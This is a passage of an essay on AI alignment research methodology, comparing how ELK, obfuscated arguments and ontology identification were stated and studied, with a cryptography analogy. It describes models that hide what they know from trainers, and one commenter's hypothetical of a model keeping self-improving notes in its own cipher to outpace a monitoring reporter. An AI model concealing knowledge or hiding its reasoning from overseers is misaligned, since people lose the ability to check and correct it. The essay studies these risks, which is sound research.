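| A minimal case that keeps the difficulty | The diamond maximizer does. De Blanc's corridor doesn't, because the agent can sense its goal | A long argument with one flaw that neither debater can find | A theft that the predictor has worked out and no viewer can see |
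| A test of success that outsiders can apply | No. People look at a translation and decide whether it seems right | Yes, once human judgement is a black box that theorists can count queries to | Half of one. People can recognise a clear failure but can't certify a success |
| Room for partial and negative results | Little | A great deal: theorems with extra conditions, and lower bounds | A great deal, though most partial results concern easier versions |
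| A reason to think a solution would repair several schemes | Yes. Any goal about the world needs it, and so does imitative generalization | Yes. Amplification has a similar fault | Yes. The human simulator survives even if debate and amplification work |

Making a problem independent of the scheme it came from was not enough to produce results. Ontology identification depended least on any scheme and had the fewest results. The obfuscated arguments problem stayed closest to its scheme, debate, which helped theorists because a debate already has players, moves, a judge and a winner. They could ask how much computation each player needs and how often the judge must consult a human.

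A clear test of success and room for partial results are the features that best match which restatements produced results. In the comments on Christiano's *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah explained why the lack of a clear test keeps outsiders away. He wrote a failure story that would fit almost any scheme: the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation its developers considered, then fails in one they didn't. He suspected that Christiano would reject this story but accept others, and he couldn't tell why. Christiano answered that he would push for details, such as why this rule of thumb kills people in that situation, but only up to a point, because nobody can specify everything. Shah thought the method was sound but did not feel able to use it himself.

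Negative results help people see when to change direction. Another commenter quoted the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who advised against working only on a proof that a task is impossible, since the task may turn out to be possible. She and her colleagues switched between looking for an algorithm and looking for an impossibility proof whenever they got stuck. Li and colleagues' lower bound was useful in this way because it showed which assumption later protocols will have to drop.

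All three problems had a minimal case and an argument that a solution would repair several schemes, so these features can't explain why the problems turned out differently, though they may still be necessary. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski makes the strongest argument for ELK's breadth. Whatever people try to teach a system through feedback, the same feedback also fits a system that has learned to model the people giving it. He treats the human simulator as one example and thinks any robust safety plan has to rule out the whole class.

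Three cases are too few to separate the effects of the five features from one another, or from the effects of the people and money involved. A better test would compare different statements of the same difficulty, and Christiano's work comes close to such a comparison.

### The same difficulty, stated twice

In a June 2020 essay, Christiano described what a model knows but trainers can't check as "inaccessible information". In December 2021 he and his co-authors described much the same difficulty as ELK. Alex Flint responded to the essay in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, and Shah summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter, but far more people worked on ELK.

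The essay defines a kind of information and explains when it would matter for safety. Shah's summary is that people only know how to train models on information people can access, but want models that use information people can't. This describes a worry clearly but doesn't specify what a solution would consist of. The ELK report, by contrast, asks for an architecture and a training procedure, and gives conditions that both must meet. The Alignment Research Center announced this as "an open problem" that it considered central to alignment.

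The examples also differ. The essay's main example is the question of what Alice is thinking, and people could disagree about the right answer even if they knew everything about her brain. Christiano and his co-authors ask whether a diamond is in a room, which has a plain answer. Restricting the problem to such questions removed many disputes about what an honest answer would be.

The link to earlier schemes was also easier to follow in the 2021 ELK report than in the essay. One reader of the essay complained that it was hard to see how inaccessible information related to amplification, which appeared only briefly at the end, and asked for more examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce. The ELK report went through the schemes one at a time, assumed that each worked, and described the reporter that would still fail.

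It also presented a series of proposals, each with its counterexample. Someone with a new idea could look up how similar ideas had failed and guess what the breaker would say. This partly addressed Shah's complaint from nine months earlier, because readers could now learn from examples which stories counted.

The most obvious other explanation for ELK's success is the prize money. In the first round alone, ARC awarded $70,000 to 8 of the 25 people whose entries it judged. ARC was also hiring in early 2022, so some entrants may have hoped for a job. Astral Codex Ten introduced ELK to a wide audience as a "technical report / contest / paradigm", and it's hard to say which of these the blog's readers were responding to.

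Burns and colleagues, the EleutherAI team and the researchers who planted secrets in models ran their experiments after the contest closed, so the prize can't directly explain their work, although the contest may have been how some of them heard of the problem. Timing probably matters more, because by late 2022 researchers had language models that could answer many factual questions and whose activations they could read, which made an experimental version of ELK possible. These experiments might have happened under another name even if Christiano had never written the report.

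Christiano's personal standing explains less, because he had already helped invent amplification and debate by 2020. The new organisation and two co-authors may have helped. His standing didn't guarantee attention either. The announcement of the ELK report by Christiano and colleagues received 90 comments on the forum where they posted it. His post on mechanistic anomaly detection, less than a year later, received 22. The later post was more technical and offered no prize, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

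The clearer statement probably does deserve credit for making the responses comparable, which a prize alone can't do. Entrants proposed ways to train a reporter, so the judges could group the proposals and answer a whole group with one counterexample. It's hard to imagine a contest based on the 2020 essay working this way unless someone had first written something like the ELK report.

### How cryptographers turned stories into a definition

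The statement of ELK is still informal, because people decide whether a failure story is plausible and whether a model really knew something. Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that the imprecision of the alignment problem is a big reason to be sceptical of his approach. In response, he compares it to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers worked by telling stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into definitions such as semantic security.

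Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced semantic security in 1982. It means, roughly, that anything an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, they could have worked out without it. They also proved that an encryption method has this property if no efficient eavesdropper can do well at a guessing game:

1. The eavesdropper has the public key, which lets anyone encrypt messages, and chooses two messages of the same length.
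2. A referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the result.
3. The eavesdropper guesses which message it was.

Anyone can be right half the time, so what counts is the advantage over guessing:

advantage = |*P*(correct guess) − 1/2|

The method is secure if every efficient eavesdropper's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᵏ for every *k* as the key length *n* grows.

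The original form of RSA, a public-key encryption method, fails this test. It encrypts a number *m* by raising it to a fixed power and keeping the remainder after division by a public number *N*. With *N* = 33 and a power of 3, a sender might use 4 for "attack" and 5 for "retreat". Since 4³ = 64, "attack" becomes 31, and since 5³ = 125, "retreat" becomes 26. An eavesdropper who receives 31 can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which one matches. However long the key is, the eavesdropper wins every time, for an advantage of 1/2, without factoring *N* or finding the secret key.

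Any public-key method that always encrypts a message the same way fails for the same reason, so the sender has to add fresh randomness. Before there was a definition, people could disagree about whether this leak mattered. The definition let them settle whether a method was secure in this sense without first agreeing on which leaks matter.

ELK has no such game yet because it lacks a referee who knows the right answer. In the guessing game, the referee knows the answer because the referee tossed the coin, but in the vault, nobody knows which answer the model has worked out. Researchers who plant a secret in a model can act as the referee and score their methods exactly, but they can only plant things that people already know.

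In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai said the analogy with cryptography had made him much more pessimistic, and asked why it had not had the same effect on Christiano. He had pointed out elsewhere that cryptographers needed decades to refine "security" into ideas such as indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. In that version of the game, the eavesdropper can also have any other encrypted message decrypted before guessing. Goldwasser and Micali's method is not secure in this sense, because the eavesdropper can turn one encryption of a message into a different encryption of the same message and have that decrypted.

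Wei Dai added that the earliest deployed public-key algorithms all turned out to be broken. Cryptographers could at least define their concepts and test their programs. He expected both to be many times harder in alignment, so researchers might get only close to a solution before they needed one. That could be worse than nothing if it made people feel safe enough to build more powerful AI.

Christiano replied that he wasn't sure why they differed, and that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where an analysis had been subtly and surprisingly wrong. In his experience, theorists could easily describe possible attacks on practical systems, and people usually ignored them because they didn't care enough about security. He expected that even he could describe attacks on most supposedly provably secure systems that their proofs didn't rule out. He also doubted how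 well the analogy held, because alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

His reply is a good defence of failure stories, which let researchers find faults long before anyone has a definition, but it is less reassuring about definitions. If an outsider can easily find attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, a precise version of ELK could also leave out the case that matters, so a method could satisfy it and still miss the theft.

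### Assumptions that come with the problem

A problem extracted from a scheme may keep some of the scheme's assumptions about what AI will be like. Soares makes this criticism of ELK in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He argues with an imaginary supporter of the plan and warns that he may be misrepresenting its real supporters.

Soares is concerned about what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI quickly becomes capable in many new areas but its alignment doesn't carry over. Under the plan he criticises, people train a reporter alongside the AI so that they can catch bad intentions early and train them away. He argues that the new abilities may not come from gradient descent, in the way that many human abilities come from culture rather than genes. The AI's concepts may also change too fast for the reporter to follow. He compares this to someone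 who has scanned mammal brains throughout evolution and understands the visual cortex well, then meets an animal that has invented language and does topology. If the reporter does keep up, it must have gone through the same sudden change, and people need a reason to think it is still honest. Soares concludes that the plan mostly assumes the hard problem away.

Soares was less critical of Wentworth's research on whether concepts have a common, objective form, because it tries to identify an AI's concepts in a way that still works when the ontology changes. That is close to ontology identification, which Soares had worked on. He therefore objects less to the question in ELK than to the setting, in which gradient descent produces the knowledge and people train a reporter to keep up with it.

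Christiano replied in the comments that ARC usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. He agreed that abilities could also come from elsewhere, such as a search inside the model or the model working out better ways to think. But he thought these cases were similar to the one ARC was studying, and that people would have to solve that one anyway. He found Soares's argument too vague to use and asked what particular computation would defeat the reporter.

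Another commenter suggested that a language model with fixed weights could write notes to itself, test the ideas in them, record what worked and use the notes to write better instructions for itself. It might keep the notes in a cipher of its own. The whole system could become much more capable without further training and outpace a reporter whose weights are also fixed. The commenter didn't think this was especially likely, but the example makes Soares's worry concrete enough for the builder–breaker game. A problem statement about what one trained network knows doesn't obviously cover this case.

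ELK also keeps the requirement that a solution add little overhead. One reviewer of the 2020 essay suspected that safety and performance conflict unavoidably, so any way of getting at inaccessible information would either reduce performance or open a new line of attack. If that is right, ELK as stated has no solution, and a version that allowed more overhead might be more useful.

In the theory of debate, treating human judgement as a black box similarly made the theorems possible and limited what they could achieve.

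### Working on the part that people can state

Wentworth had a more general objection to Christiano's reply. In a summary he admitted was uncharitable, he said Christiano was assuming that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem was not the hard part. Wentworth thought researchers usually notice similar obstacles in many strategies before they can describe those obstacles precisely. He thought they should then look for a description that covers all of those failures, because a problem based on one failure of one strategy is likely to be too narrow.

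Christiano wanted difficulties to be "concrete", meaning that people could give examples of them and explain how they defeat particular approaches. He said this didn't mean "formal". He agreed that researchers should generalise from many failures and said ARC did this every day. He complained that nobody had derived the sharp left turn from such failures, since existing strategies fail for more basic reasons.

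Christiano compared the dispute to one about man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker sits between two people and impersonates each to the other. A cryptographer proposes better ways to distribute keys. A sceptic replies that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that these proposals address only minor details. Christiano thought the cryptographer was making progress and the sceptic wasn't.

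ARC's later history gives Wentworth's side some support. The matching sampling principle gave ARC's work on rare events an exact standard of success. Anomaly detection, which was closer to the vault problem, never got one, and ARC largely set it aside. The researchers acknowledged this. They may have been right that they had to understand why models perform well before they could detect anomalies, but their effort still went to the work where they could measure progress.

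In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests using the builder–breaker game to decide which concepts need clarifying. Players start with the overall aim of avoiding catastrophe, sketch a plan and look for ways it could fail. Words such as "optimization", "agent" and "values" keep turning up in their arguments, and they can't judge the plan until they know what those words mean. The game can therefore start without a well-stated problem and help to produce one.

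Working on restatements one at a time has a weakness. Demski lists familiar sub-problems, including reward hacking, impact measures and ontological crises, and notes that no particular plan fits them all together. A solution to one of them may not be useful, because it may have the wrong form for whatever plan people eventually adopt. He therefore recommends playing the game on the whole problem for a while before choosing a part. A commenter went further, saying that nobody had yet found a lasting way to divide alignment into even two sub-problems that people could work on separately.

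ELK is partly protected against the risk that a solution would have no clear use, because its report explains how narrow answers might help people use a powerful AI safely. Ontology identification had no such plan for most of its history, so even a perfect formula for recognising diamond would have left open how to use it.

### Easier problems under the same name

Once a problem has a name, people can apply the name to an easier problem. EleutherAI, which took up the problem from Christiano and colleagues, summarizes it by saying that we have no surefire way to understand the beliefs of the models we train, so we can't be sure of recovering what they know and we don't. The summary is fair but leaves out the human simulator. A method that finds a model's opinion of a film review makes progress on the problem as summarized, but may make none on the vault problem.

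Most of the experiments on ELK used easier versions of the problem, so their successes are weaker evidence about the full problem than their failures are. A restatement can help by specifying what an easier version has to preserve. For ELK, that would at least include a dishonest reporter that does as well as an honest one on everything the trainers can check.

### Whether a clear problem makes AI safer

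Wei Dai raised a different objection in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while the problem remains unsolved. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to deployment, which leaves less time to solve the problems they don't understand. He therefore thinks work on highly legible problems may be useless or even harmful, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

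By this argument, restating a difficulty is more valuable than the research that follows. The argument depends on leaders waiting, and one commenter doubted that they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter argued that problems become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a partly legible one is a good way to make it clearer. That fits ELK, whose later experiments and failed proposals helped explain the difficulty. Researchers now understand ELK well enough to work on it, but getting a company to refuse to deploy a model until somebody solves it is much harder.

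### The restatements nobody remembers

Ontology identification, obfuscated arguments and ELK are easy to study because people named them and kept writing about them. Researchers have probably described many other difficulties from failed schemes, in comments, drafts and conversations, that nobody went on to study. Some of those may also have had a minimal case, a clear test and every other feature in the table. If so, the features matter less than these three cases suggest.

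The 2020 essay shows how easily this could happen. If Christiano had not returned to the subject, probably only a few specialists would remember the term "inaccessible information", and it would count as evidence that restating a difficulty achieves little. A fairer test, which nobody appears to have run, would start with a list of problems like Demski's, drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, and record which features each problem had and how much work followed.
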